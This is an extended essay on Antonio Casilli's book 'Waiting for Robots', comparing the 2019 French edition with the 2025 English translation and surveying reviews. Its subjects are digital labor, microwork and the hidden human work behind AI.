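# Antonio Casilli's "Waiting for Robots": The 2025 English Edition and Its Reception

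## The 2019 French book and its argument

*Waiting for Robots: The Hired Hands of Automation* is a book by the sociologist Antonio Casilli about the human work behind artificial intelligence and other automated services. The University of Chicago Press published Saskia Brown's translation from the French in January 2025. Casilli argues that automation depends on "digital labor", his term for the work of people who produce, sort and correct data for little or no pay. He also argues that technology companies have reasons to keep these people out of sight.

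According to his biography on platform.coop, Casilli is a full professor of sociology at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris and co-directs the research program DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor). The French edition, *En attendant les robots. Enquête sur le travail du clic* ("Waiting for Robots: An Investigation of Click Work"), went on sale on 3 January 2019, and Casilli announced it to an Italian mailing list the same day (*Novità editoriale*, 2019). The book grew out of the thesis for his habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral students. In a review for *Management international*, also titled *En attendant les robots*, Besson (2021) counted 393 pages, more than 60 of them notes.

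In an interview for the French site Le Vent Se Lève, Casilli told Laheurte (2023) that the title was not his choice and that he had meant it only for the last chapter. It alludes to Constantine Cavafy's poem *Waiting for the Barbarians* and Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, both about people waiting for an arrival that never happens. Casilli sees the same mixture of impatience and fear in how people talk about automation. In French, *robots* also rhymes with *Godot*.

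### From data to hidden workers

Casilli was writing against a 2013 forecast by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, repeated in many news stories, that 47 percent of US jobs were open to automation. In *Waiting for robots* (2021), an English-language article that restates much of the book, he contrasted this estimate with a study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that found only 9 percent of jobs at high risk. He also borrowed the economist David Autor's example of cash machines. Banks that installed them could open branches more cheaply, and over the following decades they employed more people. Martin Gibert, in *Cannibal Machine*, a review that appeared in English in January 2020, took from the book a different lesson about cash machines: customers now do some of what tellers used to do.

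To explain where the work goes, Casilli starts with how machine learning operates. A program learns to recognize pedestrians by finding patterns in an enormous number of examples, rather than by following a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, and somebody has to mark the pedestrian in each picture. After the product goes on sale, people still have to check its output and correct its mistakes, and sometimes they do the job themselves. The French edition opens with an intern at a company that advertises an AI service. The intern soon discovers, in Besson's summary, that people in Madagascar do most of the work by hand.

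Platforms organize this labor cheaply. A platform, in Casilli's sense, is a digital service that matches groups of users, such as riders and drivers, and draws data and income from what they do. It relies on taskification, which splits a complex job into small standard tasks and hands them out separately, so that any worker can replace any other. It also relies on datafication, which Casilli defined as turning every productive gesture into a data point. He compares the two with Taylorism, the early twentieth-century "scientific management" that broke factory work into timed steps, and sees them as a finer division of labor and a way of controlling workers rather than a technical breakthrough. But he stressed to Laheurte that Taylor's managers planned work by the day or the week, whereas an algorithm matches a worker with a task at the moment the task comes up.

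Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for tiny paid tasks that Amazon opened in 2005, is a famous symbol of this concealment. It is named after an eighteenth-century chess automaton with a human player inside, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, presented it as "artificial artificial intelligence". Other companies are less candid, and Casilli thinks they have both investors and employees in mind. Investors want to hear about machines. Telling employees that a robot could do their work makes the work look worthless and the employees easier to discipline.

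So a company that automates usually replaces its workers with others who cost less and have less security. The Tall Rob Report's *Waiting for Robots* (2025), a blog review with page references, quotes the English edition's description of the replacements as "other humans, who are hidden from view, underpaid, and facing work instability".

Casilli goes much further in a passage that Besson quotes from the French edition, where he calls truly autonomous intelligent systems a logical impossibility. He argues that human intelligence keeps changing, so an artificial copy of it will always need updating, and only humans can do the updating. If he is right, some people will always have work to do for machines, but the argument doesn't establish how many or whether they will be badly paid. Gibert raised a related doubt when he asked what would happen to the model if unsupervised learning, which needs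 no labeled examples, became widespread. Casilli could reply that unlabeled text and pictures also come from people, and that he counts much of their posting as labor. But if nearly every trace of human activity counts as labor, the forecast becomes very hard to refute, and a paid annotator can learn little from it about next year's income.

Casilli thinks that platforms, unlike robots, could end work by making it so informal that employers no longer recognize it or pay for it. He writes that whether platforms succeed depends on political struggles still to come.

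### Three types of digital labor

A courier for a delivery app does on-demand digital labor. The visible work is carrying meals, but the courier's movements, even between orders, also supply data that help to train navigation systems, target advertisements and set prices, according to The Tall Rob Report's account of the English edition. Casilli's most detailed example in the 2021 article is Uber. He cites a report that drivers spend almost two-thirds of their working day producing data on the app while they drive around or wait for a ride. Passengers produce data too. When a concert at Madison Square Garden in New York ended on 21 March 2015, several hundred people opened the app at once. The pricing algorithm multiplied fares, and a ride that usually earned a driver 10 dollars could bring in 40 or 50. Passengers who refused to pay that much and waited, or walked to a cheaper zone, kept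 producing data as long as they used the app.

In microwork, by contrast, someone sits at a screen and labels images, for example marking the cars, traffic lights and lanes in pictures from a self-driving car's cameras so that the software can learn to tell them apart. The worker may not know what a task is for. In his 2022 English lecture slides, *Automation, fauxtomation, and the future of work*, Casilli quotes a 45-year-old whose job was to draw boxes around tomatoes and who supposed that this must be useful to someone. Such a task usually pays a few cents. One study Casilli cites put average earnings on Mechanical Turk below two dollars an hour, and clients there can refuse to pay.

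Digital laborers are hard to count. Besson found that the book's figures range from 40 million to several hundred million worldwide. Some microworkers are also two steps away from the client, because a skilled freelancer accepts a complex job, divides it and passes on the pieces.

Casilli defines the third type, social media labor, broadly enough to include whatever users do to keep a service like Google or Facebook running. Solving a captcha, the small test websites use to keep out bots, therefore counts even though it involves no social network. In the early 2010s Google's version, reCAPTCHA, showed distorted words from scanned books that text-recognition software had failed to read. Everyone who typed one in helped train that software for Google Books. Google later switched to pictures of traffic lights and vehicles, which helped with computer vision at Waymo, the self-driving car company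 owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

The lecture slides label the three types underpaid, micropaid and unpaid. The borders between them are loose, and Besson complained that social media labor and on-demand digital labor are hard to tell apart. The looseness is part of Casilli's argument, since he describes a continuum from people who click for a fraction of a cent to people who click for nothing.

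### Whether unpaid use is work

The dispute is over the unpaid end of that continuum. Casilli had already debated it with the sociologist Dominique Cardon in a 2015 book, *Qu'est-ce que le digital labor ?*. *Antonio A. Casilli, Waiting for Robots* (Lamoureux, 2025) describes the issue in that debate as whether such activity is coerced or disinterested.

Some people deny that posting and commenting online is work, pointing out that users do it freely and enjoy it. Casilli labels this position "hedonistic". Its supporters see a new culture of amateurs in this activity. Pallez (2019) reports in *Le digital labor* that some researchers go further and see in it a more open and democratic social intelligence.

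Casilli thinks enjoyment is a poor test of whether an activity is work, since plenty of paid work is pleasant and social media can be a chore. He cites field studies in which working-class young people describe having to be on Facebook to control what others reveal about them. He asks instead whether the activity creates value for someone else, and under whose rules. In I'MTech's *From personal data to artificial intelligence*, a February 2019 English article about the French book, he describes clicks and posts as a source of value that platforms trace, measure and regulate through their terms of use. Most of that value lies in data rather than in content. The book puts active contributors at only about 1 percent of users, Pallez notes, so the argument that contributors are amateurs enjoying themselves leaves out nearly everyone whose profile and reactions the platform uses.

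Casilli also compares users with people who are paid to do the same things. A paid moderator removes violent videos, and a user who reports one does a little of that job for free. Click farms pay people to like pages, and fake clicks on Facebook reportedly brought in 200 million dollars in 2013. Casilli reasons that if a like from a click farm is work, so is a like from anyone else. For captchas, he cites their inventor, Luis von Ahn, who described reCAPTCHA's users as a "workforce" in the journal *Science* in 2008. By 2010 a Russian platform was paying people to solve the tests. A few hundred people in Massachusetts went to court in 2015 to have Google recognize them as employees, but failed.

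Casilli's 2024 handbook chapter *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, which develops the same material, connects these ideas with older disputes about what counts as work. Feminists in the 1970s demanded wages for housework, which others had passed off as love. In 1977 Dallas Smythe argued that audiences work for advertisers just by giving commercial media their time. Companies had customers assemble their own furniture and print their own tickets. Societies have changed their minds about what counts as work before, in both directions, and this history is probably the best support for Casilli's refusal to define work by its everyday meaning.

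Gibert accepts most of the case and considers the click farms its most decisive part, but he writes that Casilli seems to overlook the value of the free services users receive, which makes sharing their information a good deal. Sharing a review of an interesting book also spreads knowledge, he adds, and attention is good for the ego. In the 2021 article, Casilli answers the point about free services only in part, by observing that some of them are hardly finished products. Translation tools, for example, can remain permanently in testing while their users correct them.

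The click farms are weaker evidence than Gibert suggests. Paying some people to click does not make every user's click work, just as professional football does not make a game in the park a job. The farms do show that likes can be sold, so a user who gives one for free provides something a company could otherwise have bought. Nobody can say with confidence how much a like is worth. Gibert repeats Casilli's figure of 0.008 dollars for a click in India in 2019, while Besson found values in the book ranging from 0.0005 to 174 dollars for a single like.

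### The remedies

Casilli told I'MTech that data is a collective resource that platforms have privatized, and that they should return its value to the public through taxation. He does not ask platforms to pay people for each click.

In the conclusion of the French edition, Casilli weighs this collective approach against employee status, which would give digital laborers the protections of a formal job. He grants that employee status suits couriers, drivers and others whose work already resembles employment. But it does little for someone solving a captcha, and he doubts that it can work in a global labor market. He therefore leans towards treating data as a commons, with platforms that users and workers own together, an idea he takes from Trebor Scholz's writing on "platform cooperativism". The sociologist Dominique Méda, who wrote the afterword, proposes a more modest change. She would keep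 labor law but define employment by a company's control over a worker rather than by formal subordination.

Casilli pairs the commons with an income. Gibert, in *Cannibale machine*, the French original of his review, calls it a *revenu social numérique*, a phrase Casilli takes from Jean-Marie Monnier and Carlo Vercellone. The English term is universal digital income, which Publishers Weekly's *Waiting for Robots* (2024) describes as a tax on technology companies' profits from user data, with the proceeds going to the public.

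Casilli had outlined the mechanism in *Antonio Casilli*, Ciccarelli's December 2017 interview with him for the Italian newspaper *il manifesto*. If Google has 30 million users in Italy, he said, Italy should tax the profits from those users' activities, however few offices or data centers Google has there, and use the money to fund a basic income. He later told Arets, in *The myth of automation*, that this is not a "robot tax", because he does not believe robots are replacing workers, and that people would receive the basic income on top of other social benefits. The scheme avoids having to put a price on each like, but tax authorities would still have to work out how much of a company's profit comes from users in one country. Besson objected that Casilli names no social force that could bring about such alternatives.

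### English-language readers before 2025

Much of this had reached English readers years before the translation. The *il manifesto* interview, which the newspaper also published in English, appeared more than a year before the French edition and includes the claim that "the consumer is a producer". In it, Casilli mainly addressed trade unionists, urging them to take up the cause of at least 100 million microworkers along with that of couriers and warehouse staff. He said their struggles have digital labor in common. In *We need a political subject capable to think an alternative to digital*, an interview for the *Green European Journal*, Casilli (2018) argued that work is changing form rather than disappearing.

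Gibert's review summarized the book, with page references, for English readers, most of whom could not read the French original. It also placed Casilli beside Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, whose English-language book *Ghost Work* (2019) had drawn attention to the same hidden workforce.

Casilli published an article in the Brazilian journal *Sociologias* in 2021 under the same title that the translation would later use. It also covers the pandemic, citing reports that activity on microwork platforms had risen by more than 30 percent since March 2020. The article is blunter about the future than most of his interviews. Casilli wrote, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that human-level AI remained out of reach of current methods and that automated systems would always need some human intervention.

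## What was changed for the English edition

Casilli updated the book to cover generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost four years after the French edition came out. Joseph Cothrel, who reviewed the translation for the Chicago magazine Newcity, called the updating "quite thorough". In an extract reprinted by the University of Chicago Press, he adds that Casilli discusses such tools throughout and that the notes cite many sources from after 2019. But the book's structure is the same, and most of the new material that reviewers describe adds examples for claims Casilli had already made.

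According to *My New Book 'Waiting for Robots' Is Out Now* (Casilli, 2025), the translation appeared on 8 January 2025. It has 336 pages and cost $27.50 in paperback. Publishers Weekly reviewed it on 17 October 2024, so the text must have been more or less final by then. The latest event from the book that any reviewer mentions is a European vote in April 2024. The update therefore covers roughly ChatGPT's first year and a half.

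### Announced changes and confirmed ones

In *New Edition of "Waiting for Robots"*, written before the book came out, Casilli promised a "comprehensive update" and named three subjects: the working conditions of the "data trainers" behind ChatGPT, the spread of platforms and remote work during the pandemic, and the failure of Uber's self-driving car. When the book came out, he also listed government policy and recent efforts by workers to organize against platforms. His school, Télécom Paris, called the edition "updated and expanded" and mentioned large language models, the programs that chatbots run on.

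Some additions are easy to confirm because they concern events after the French edition was published in January 2019. In 2022 a court in Brazil ordered the data annotation company Ixia to reclassify its "crowdworkers" as employees. According to Publishers Weekly, Casilli presents the ruling as a model for turning freelance digital work into salaried jobs. Samuel Lamoureux compared the two editions and found that Casilli also discusses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 and welcomes the supply-chain law that the European Union voted through in April 2024, which aims to prevent human rights violations.

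The Ixia ruling may also point to a shift in Casilli's remedies. In 2019 he leaned towards treating data as a commons and doubted that employee status could help most digital laborers. Lamoureux's account of the new conclusion puts employee-style rights first, including unemployment insurance and union representation, and cooperatives second. Perhaps Casilli now sees more value in employment law, or perhaps both reviewers stressed the more familiar half of his program. In the preface he still asks society to pay for digital labor collectively, which a court ruling about one company's staff cannot achieve.

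The Uber update is less clear. *Esperando a los robots*, the Spanish translation of the 2019 text, already describes "driverless" cars that carry a human operator while remote annotators help the software read road signs. An Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in March 2018, before the French edition appeared. The sale of Uber's self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora must be new, since Casilli mentioned it as recent in his 2021 article. The evidence for the Uber update, and for the coverage of ChatGPT's data trainers' conditions and new worker organizing, consists of announcements by Casilli and his school. None of the three changes has been checked against the English text.

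### The two tables of contents

Casilli kept all eight chapters in the same order, divided into the same three parts.

| | French edition, 2019 | English edition, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Front | No foreword or preface | Foreword by Sarah T. Roberts; preface |
| | Introduction | Introduction |
| 1 | Les humains vont-ils remplacer les robots ? | Will Humans Replace Robots? |
| 2 | De quoi une plateforme numérique est-elle le nom ? | What's in a Digital Platform? |
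| 3 | Le digital labor à la demande | On-Demand Digital Labor |
| 4 | Le micro-travail | Microwork |
| 5 | Le travail social en réseau | Social Media Labor |
| 6 | Travailler hors travail | Work Outside Work |
| 7 | De quel type de travail le digital labor relève-t-il ? | How Do We Classify Digital Labor? |
| 8 | Subjectivité au travail, mondialisation et automation | Subjectivity at Work, Globalization, and Automation |
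| | Conclusion | Conclusion: What Is to Be Done? |
| Back | Afterword by Dominique Méda; no index | No afterword; index |

The French chapter titles come from Besson. The French edition probably had no preface, judging by the Spanish translation, which has none and keeps Méda's afterword. The English edition drops that afterword, which included Méda's more modest proposal for reforming the employment contract. It also adds an index, which Besson thought such a crowded book badly needed.

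Roberts teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles, and wrote *Behind the Screen*, a study of the people who remove violent and pornographic posts from social media. In her foreword she says the book arrives "just in time", when people are attaching their greatest hopes or fears to tools such as ChatGPT. She adds that the "digit" in "digital labor" means a finger as well as a number, and that fingers leave prints on whatever they touch.

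The English edition has fewer pages than the French one. Page size and type could account for that, so the difference doesn't show that Casilli cut anything.

### What Lamoureux found

Lamoureux, a professor at Université TÉLUQ in Quebec, focuses on the additions in his review, published in French in *La Nouvelle Revue du Travail* in April 2025. Casilli has reworked the introduction, where he now compares AI to a used car because both need a lot of maintenance to keep running. People in poorer countries do most of AI's maintenance, which the industry calls "verification". Casilli has lightly revised the first chapter to include newer statistics, and he still argues there that AI will degrade work rather than abolish it.

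In the second chapter, Casilli uses Twitter to illustrate taskification. After Musk bought the company, its staff fell from 7,500 to 1,000, and it handed fact-checking to its users, who each do a small part of the work for free. This is a good example of paid work becoming unpaid. But Twitter's employees did much more than check facts, so most of the 6,500 lost jobs are weak evidence that work was passed on to users.

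The chapters on the three types of digital labor now cover the pandemic. The share of US workers doing on-demand work doubled in 2021, from 8 to 16 percent, and the number of social media users worldwide grew by 10 percent between 2021 and 2022. Lamoureux also reports from the book that pay for online tasks fell as competition grew, while accidents at work rose in sectors where health insurance is rare. Pay can fall in a growing market if the number of workers grows faster than the number of tasks, as one would expect when lockdowns leave many people at home without an income.

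Lamoureux asks whether microwork can keep growing when ChatGPT seems to work without any special training. Casilli answers that such systems still need people to train them, to verify their output and sometimes to imitate them. Verifiers help language models keep up with foreign languages and regional accents. Lamoureux's example of imitation is people who do the work of an "intelligent" security camera by watching for shoplifters. That is a real deception, but it is weak evidence about ChatGPT, since a camera service is a different product. The division into training, verification and imitation comes from an article that Casilli published with Paola Tubaro and Marion Coville in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

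Casilli also fits generative AI into an older account of how platforms make money. In 2019 he distinguished three kinds of value that platforms draw from users: their ratings and comments sort information, their personal data can be sold, and their activity can train AI. The new edition illustrates the third with posts from X and WordPress, which Lamoureux says helped to train OpenAI's models. Casilli grants that the web is now full of synthetic data produced by AI, but he maintains that the most reliable data still come from users of apps and social networks and from microworkers. Lamoureux counts this link between digital labor and generative AI among the edition's main contributions.

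Lamoureux identifies no omissions, and he believes that events since 2019 have only strengthened Casilli's original theses. He is a sympathetic reader who wrote in 2020 about claiming employee status as a way to disrupt the business of social media. Besson was more critical, objecting in 2021 that Casilli overlooked the use of AI and other software in ordinary companies, where most people work. Generative AI has made this objection more pressing, because office staff now use chatbots in jobs that no platform organizes. Lamoureux mentions no reply to it.

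He also does not mention the French edition's boldest claim, that truly autonomous intelligent systems are a logical impossibility. In its description of the book, the publisher claims more cautiously that most automation needs human labor "and likely always will". If Casilli softened the passage itself, that would matter more than any new example, but this has not been checked against the English text either.

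### How people train a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Nobody has to label this text, although people wrote most of it. The model can then continue a passage fluently but often fails to answer a question or follow an instruction. To fix this, companies pay people to train it further, usually in two stages.

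In the first stage, workers write model answers to questions and requests, and the chatbot learns to imitate them. In the second, the chatbot produces several answers to the same request, and workers rank them. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons between pairs. From many comparisons, a second program, called a reward model, learns to score answers. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely it is, according to the model, that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The chatbot then produces many new answers, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely, a process engineers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nobody has to read each new answer, so a limited amount of ranking can guide far more training than people could supervise directly.

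Other workers read passages about violence, sexual abuse or hatred and label them by type. Engineers use these labels to train a filter that can recognize such material in the training data or in the chatbot's replies. In his handbook chapter, Casilli cites Billy Perrigo's January 2023 *Time* article about Kenyan workers who did this kind of labeling. According to its headline, OpenAI used these workers, who were paid less than 2 dollars an hour.

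Labeling and ranking fit Casilli's category of microwork well, at least when companies pay by the piece. Writing example answers fits less well, because a good answer to a medical or legal question may take an expert an hour and is hardly a tiny, standard task that any other worker could do. Ordinary users also do unpaid work when they rate or correct a chatbot's reply. Casilli would class this as social media labor, along with the old posts the model first learned from. Couriers and drivers contribute much less to chatbots, since their data mainly concern places, routes and prices.

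### Turing, Wittgenstein and "inconspicuous" labor

The French edition begins with the intern and the hidden workers in Madagascar, and Casilli suggests a motto for their company: humans steal the jobs of robots. According to a review on Payberah's blog, the English edition opens instead with a contrast between the mathematician Alan Turing and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Turing thought that a machine could reproduce human thinking by following instructions. Wittgenstein, in the blog's summary, held that machines calculate on the basis of human knowledge and training, without understanding. Besson found the same contrast in the French edition, where Casilli quotes Wittgenstein's remark that Turing's machines are really humans who calculate. Only its place at the front seems to be new, and it is unclear whether it appears in the preface or the introduction. The line about stealing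 robots' jobs is also in the English edition, and Casilli's *Review of My Book "Waiting for Robots" in the MIT Technology Review* reproduces a quotation containing it.

*Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games* (Lupacchini, 2026) notes that the remark comes from Wittgenstein's *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*. Turing had designed his imaginary machine by analyzing how a person calculates with pencil and paper, so Wittgenstein had a point about where the idea came from, but he was not predicting that companies would hire people to label data. Payberah's blog treats the hidden workforce as evidence that Wittgenstein was right and Turing wrong, but a machine could need a lot of human teaching and still end up thinking, as children do.

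The idea of "inconspicuous" labor also predates the English edition. Andrew Robinson, reviewing the book for *Nature*, picked out Casilli's phrase "the presence of inconspicuous labour in AI solutions". In French, Casilli had divided digital labor into *ostensible* activities, such as delivering a meal or posting a video, and *non ostensible* ones, such as preparing and processing data. He had also already cited Thorstein Veblen and Jethro Lieberman, the two writers behind the English term. Veblen, an economist, coined "conspicuous consumption" for spending that displays a person's status. In 1970 Lieberman, a legal scholar, inverted the phrase to "inconspicuous production", meaning the routine chores that a job requires but clients do not see.

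In the handbook chapter, Casilli distinguishes the inconspicuous part of a job from "invisible work". Invisible work usually means a whole occupation that society undervalues, such as housework, whereas every job has an inconspicuous part. A lawyer argues in front of a judge but also files papers. Lieberman expected machines to take over such chores, but Casilli thinks they are the hardest part to automate, because they depend on context and unwritten know-how. He cites a 2020 article in which GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, handled the natural logarithm of pi more easily than the question of how many feet fit in a shoe. The example is outdated, since today's chatbots have no trouble with either question.

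In 2019 Casilli gave a different reason why the hidden data work could not be automated, writing that it is needed to achieve automation. This does not follow, since people needed hand tools to make the first machine tools, and machine tools now make other machine tools. Whether AI can do the same with its own training data is an empirical question.

### Saskia Brown's translation

The new subtitle, "The Hired Hands of Automation", describes the workers, whereas the French one describes the research by calling the book an investigation. The English subtitle also resembles a favorite expression of Casilli's, the *petites mains* ("little hands") of artificial intelligence. *Petites mains* is a French idiom for seamstresses and others who do humble work behind the scenes. But "hired" leaves out the unpaid users to whom Casilli devotes a chapter. In his release announcement he mistakenly called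 the book "The Hidden Hands of Automation", which describes its contents better. The Italian publisher had chosen a harsher title, *Schiavi del clic* ("Slaves of the Click"), which Ciccarelli (2020) contrasts with the more evocative French original.

The rhyme between *robots* and *Godot* is lost in English, and Roberts explains the joke in her foreword, as The Tall Rob Report notes. "Taskification" also loses part of the meaning of the French *tâcheronnisation*, which comes from *tâcheron*, a laborer paid by the job and, in everyday speech, a drudge. The English word evokes the tasks but not the person whom the process degrades. Juan Riveros, who translated the book into Spanish, had the same difficulty and chose words meaning fragmentation and division into parcels. "Digital labor" needed no translation because Casilli had used the English phrase in French to avoid the several meanings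 of *travail*.

The English edition calls the third type of digital labor "social media labor". Casilli's 2021 article called it "social networked labor", which is literal but awkward. The new term is easier to read, but it makes the category sound narrower than it is, since Casilli also includes search queries and captchas.

Cothrel writes that Brown's translation "preserves the force of Casilli's polemical style". Besson had also found the French original forceful, with striking phrases and counterintuitive arguments, but complained that Casilli kept returning to the same themes and that readers could easily lose the thread.

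## Reviews of the English edition, 2024 to 2026

Most reviewers praised the English edition, but they drew very different advice from it. One blogger read it as a case for abstaining from AI, while an engineering magazine recommended it to people who design automated systems. Few reviewers objected explicitly, and the clearest objection was to Casilli's proposed remedy rather than his account of how AI works.

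### Trade notices

Publishers Weekly, a trade magazine that reviews books before publication for shops and libraries, called the book a "feisty manifesto" in a one-paragraph notice in October 2024. The unsigned reviewer took its main warning to be that work will get worse rather than vanish, which makes the dangers of AI "more mundane, if no less insidious" than people commonly imagine. The example in the review is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where freelancers earn less than 5 dollars an hour for tasks such as picking out images of hot dogs.

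The notice also reports Casilli's argument that unemployment is low in countries with heavily automated workplaces, such as Japan and South Korea, because automated machines need people to design and maintain them. The low unemployment does count against predictions that robots will leave everyone without work. But both countries have aging populations, so companies there may be buying robots because workers are scarce. Unemployment figures also don't count laid-off workers who have taken worse jobs. And the people who design and maintain factory robots tend to be skilled employees, unlike the hidden clickworkers in the rest of the book.

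Kirkus Reviews, another American trade magazine, described the book as "a disturbing look at AI and exploitative labor" and credited Casilli with "a mountain of research". Its reviewer highlighted, without questioning, his forecast that the startling pace of AI will probably increase the need for low-value human input.

Publishers Weekly had called universal digital income, Casilli's plan to tax platforms' profits from user data, "bold and original". Kirkus also found it compelling but added near the end of its review that "implementation would be difficult", without giving reasons. The difficulty depends largely on who would get the money. Kirkus describes a basic income for digital workers, so somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and Casilli's definition includes anyone who has solved a captcha. Publishers Weekly describes payments to the public, which matches Casilli's own accounts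 and avoids that problem. Casilli has a weaker answer to Besson's earlier complaint that he doesn't say who would bring about such changes.

Two other trade publications were briefer, at least in the extracts on the University of Chicago Press's page for the book. Library Journal recommended it as a "philosophical exploration" of the human labor that AI requires. The extract from The Bookseller describes the book's subject without giving an opinion.

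### The science press

*Science* reviewed the book a month before *Nature*, according to Casilli in *Selected as ‘Nature’ Journal Top Science Pick*. Its reviewers, Dov Greenbaum and Mark Gerstein, praised his "incisive analysis of the hidden human costs of AI" and "a compelling framework" for imagining a fairer digital future, and called the book essential reading on the ethical and social side of technology. Their review was warmer than the one in Kirkus, whose reviewer thought the book was "perhaps" a good place to start thinking about solutions. In the publisher's extract, Greenbaum and Gerstein don't say which of Casilli's remedies persuaded them.

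Andrew Robinson's notice in *Nature*, from February 2025, is only four sentences long in Casilli's copy. Robinson compares AI to the dumbwaiters at Thomas Jefferson's dinners, small lifts that seemed to bring up the food by themselves while enslaved staff worked them from the basement. The comparison captures the concealment well and fits services in which a person secretly does what a machine supposedly does, but it fits the training of AI less well. Jefferson needed his staff at every dinner, whereas a company can use a model many times after the people who labeled its data have finished. The comparison is therefore weak support for Casilli's forecast that the need for human labor will last.

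Bryan Gardiner discussed the book in the same month in "Are friends electric?", a group review for MIT Technology Review. In the passage Casilli reproduces on his website, Gardiner starts with the Voder, an early speech synthesizer. The press and public took it for a more or less autonomous machine, although it depended on trained operators called Voderettes. Gardiner thinks companies still rely on people in this way but now hide them, "usually on purpose".

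Gardiner finds "a convincing case" that automation merely breaks work into smaller and more demeaning tasks. That claim may be too strong, since some jobs can disappear while others break into pieces. He lists what Google gained from captchas, including help with reading house numbers for Street View, and enjoys the irony that a test for telling people from robots makes people work on producing more robots. But his example also shows a task disappearing, because Google's switch from distorted words to pictures made the old task obsolete, even though it gave users a new one.

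### Readers with other interests

The Tall Rob Report, a blog, published a long review on 11 February 2025. Its author once worked as a "dish machine operator" and applies Casilli's argument to that job. The machine washed nearly everything, but a person had to clear the tables, rinse and load the dishes, dry them afterwards and know which ones the cooks needed next. Diners did not see this work. The story illustrates how much work people do to keep a machine useful, but Casilli's argument leaves open whether a restaurant with a dish machine still needs fewer dishwashers.

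This review also includes details that most others leave out. Microworkers cannot take their rights or skills from one platform to another. People who post restaurant reviews or gaming videos do "hope labor", unpaid work in the hope of a career, and it tends to tie them to one platform. Many platform workers also have to supply their own phones, vehicles and Wi-Fi but get no share of the profits.

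The blogger concludes that all this makes "a strong case for resisting and abstaining from this technology altogether". That conclusion needs more argument than the review provides. If customers gave up AI, microworkers would lose what income they have, and taxing profits would raise less for Casilli's digital income. Abstaining is also nearly impossible if solving a captcha counts as working for AI. Payberah's undated blog note is closer to Casilli's own politics. Payberah presents the book as a Marxist account of how platforms extract surplus value, the part of what workers produce that exceeds their pay, and points to cooperatives and a data commons as alternatives.

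The economist Diane Coyle reviewed the book on her blog, The Enlightened Economist. In her view, the book's "powerful point" is that AI depends completely on continuing human input. She expects this to last, partly because generative AI needs human-made material to avoid model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models learn from other models' output. She also reasons that people will need money to pay for digital services.

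Neither argument implies that anyone will earn a decent wage. A platform can depend completely on its workers as a group and still pay each of them very little if it can easily replace any one of them. Coyle seems to recognize this, because she writes that present market structures favor the owners of robots. Her point that customers need money supports Casilli's digital income as much as it supports a future with plenty of jobs, since people can spend a public payment as well as a wage.

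The reviewer for *Choice*, a review journal for academic libraries, read the book as a study of how platforms change relations between employers and employees and increasingly exploit workers. The review mentioned the workers' campaigns and the political resistance to them, and rated the book "Recommended". The *European Journal of Cultural Studies* published its three-page *Book Review* (2025) online on 20 May 2025 and in print in April 2026. Few other scholarly journals seem to have reviewed the English edition, apart from *La Nouvelle Revue du Travail*, which published Lamoureux's review in French.

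Fagan (2025) recommends the book in *The Hidden Workforce Behind Smart Automation*, published in August 2025 in *Power Transmission Engineering*, a magazine for people who specify and buy gears, bearings and motors. He says Casilli opposes "magical thinking" rather than automation, and argues that engineers who know where an "intelligent" system relies on people will plan better and build better systems. One of his examples is predictive maintenance, which uses sensor readings to forecast when a machine will fail. He writes that workers, often on contract in low-wage regions, label the vibration patterns and clean the sensor data. He gives no source for this, and other reviewers do not mention factory sensors. It may well happen, but a factory's own technicians are probably better at recognizing a failing bearing than outside workers hired through a platform.

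Fagan's view on whether to use the technology is closer to Casilli's than the Tall Rob Report's is, since Casilli's remedies assume that platforms will keep operating. But Fagan reduces those remedies to "transparency and accountability". He leaves out the tax, employee status and cooperatives, and an engineer could follow all of his advice without paying any data worker more.

Fagan introduces his longest quotation from Casilli with "he writes", but the words match Casilli's answers in Ciccarelli's interview for *il manifesto*, conducted seven years before the translation appeared. Brown translated the book from French and the interview was for an Italian newspaper, so the same English sentences are unlikely to appear in both. The passage shows what Casilli thought before ChatGPT, so it can't show what he added for the new edition.

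### Where the reviewers disagree

Reviewers differ on whether Casilli thinks workers will lose their jobs. According to Publishers Weekly, he contends that robots will not replace human workers. Trebor Scholz, in an endorsement for the publisher, credits him with debunking "the myth of AI-driven job replacement". Gardiner thinks that Casilli expects badly paid or unpaid digital workers to replace white-collar staff. The publisher's extract from *Jacobin*, an American socialist magazine, also says that other humans are replacing human workers, as does the sentence that the Tall Rob Report quotes from the introduction, which describes the replacements as hidden and underpaid.

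Gardiner's reading is therefore the better one, and it makes the book less comforting than Scholz suggests, because a translator who loses work to a program and a low-paid proofreader has still lost it. It also makes Casilli's claim harder to test. Mass layoffs would refute the claim that AI replaces nobody, but they are to be expected if the work moves to lower-paid people. A critic therefore has to find out whether anyone elsewhere took over the work and how many hours they spend on it.

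Several readers concentrate on microwork in poorer countries. The newsletter of *Frontline*, an Indian magazine, uses Gray and Suri's phrase "ghost work" for the labeling and moderation that millions of people in these countries do "for cents per task". Matthaios Tsimitakis, writing for Creatives Unite, points to "data factories" in Africa, Latin America and China and calls their workers human robots. These descriptions make the book sound narrower than it is, since Casilli also writes about couriers in rich countries and everyone who uses social media.

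The English-language reviewers say surprisingly little about unpaid users, the main subject of the French dispute. Gardiner simply calls solving captchas "free work". The Tall Rob blogger is astonished by the idea that couriers should be paid for the data they produce as they move around, but accepts it. Neither asks whether enjoyment or free services might count as payment, as Gibert did in 2020. None of the English-language reviewers takes up Besson's complaint that Casilli neglects ordinary companies. The sharpest criticism of the book still comes from readers of the French edition.

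### Extracts, endorsements and honors

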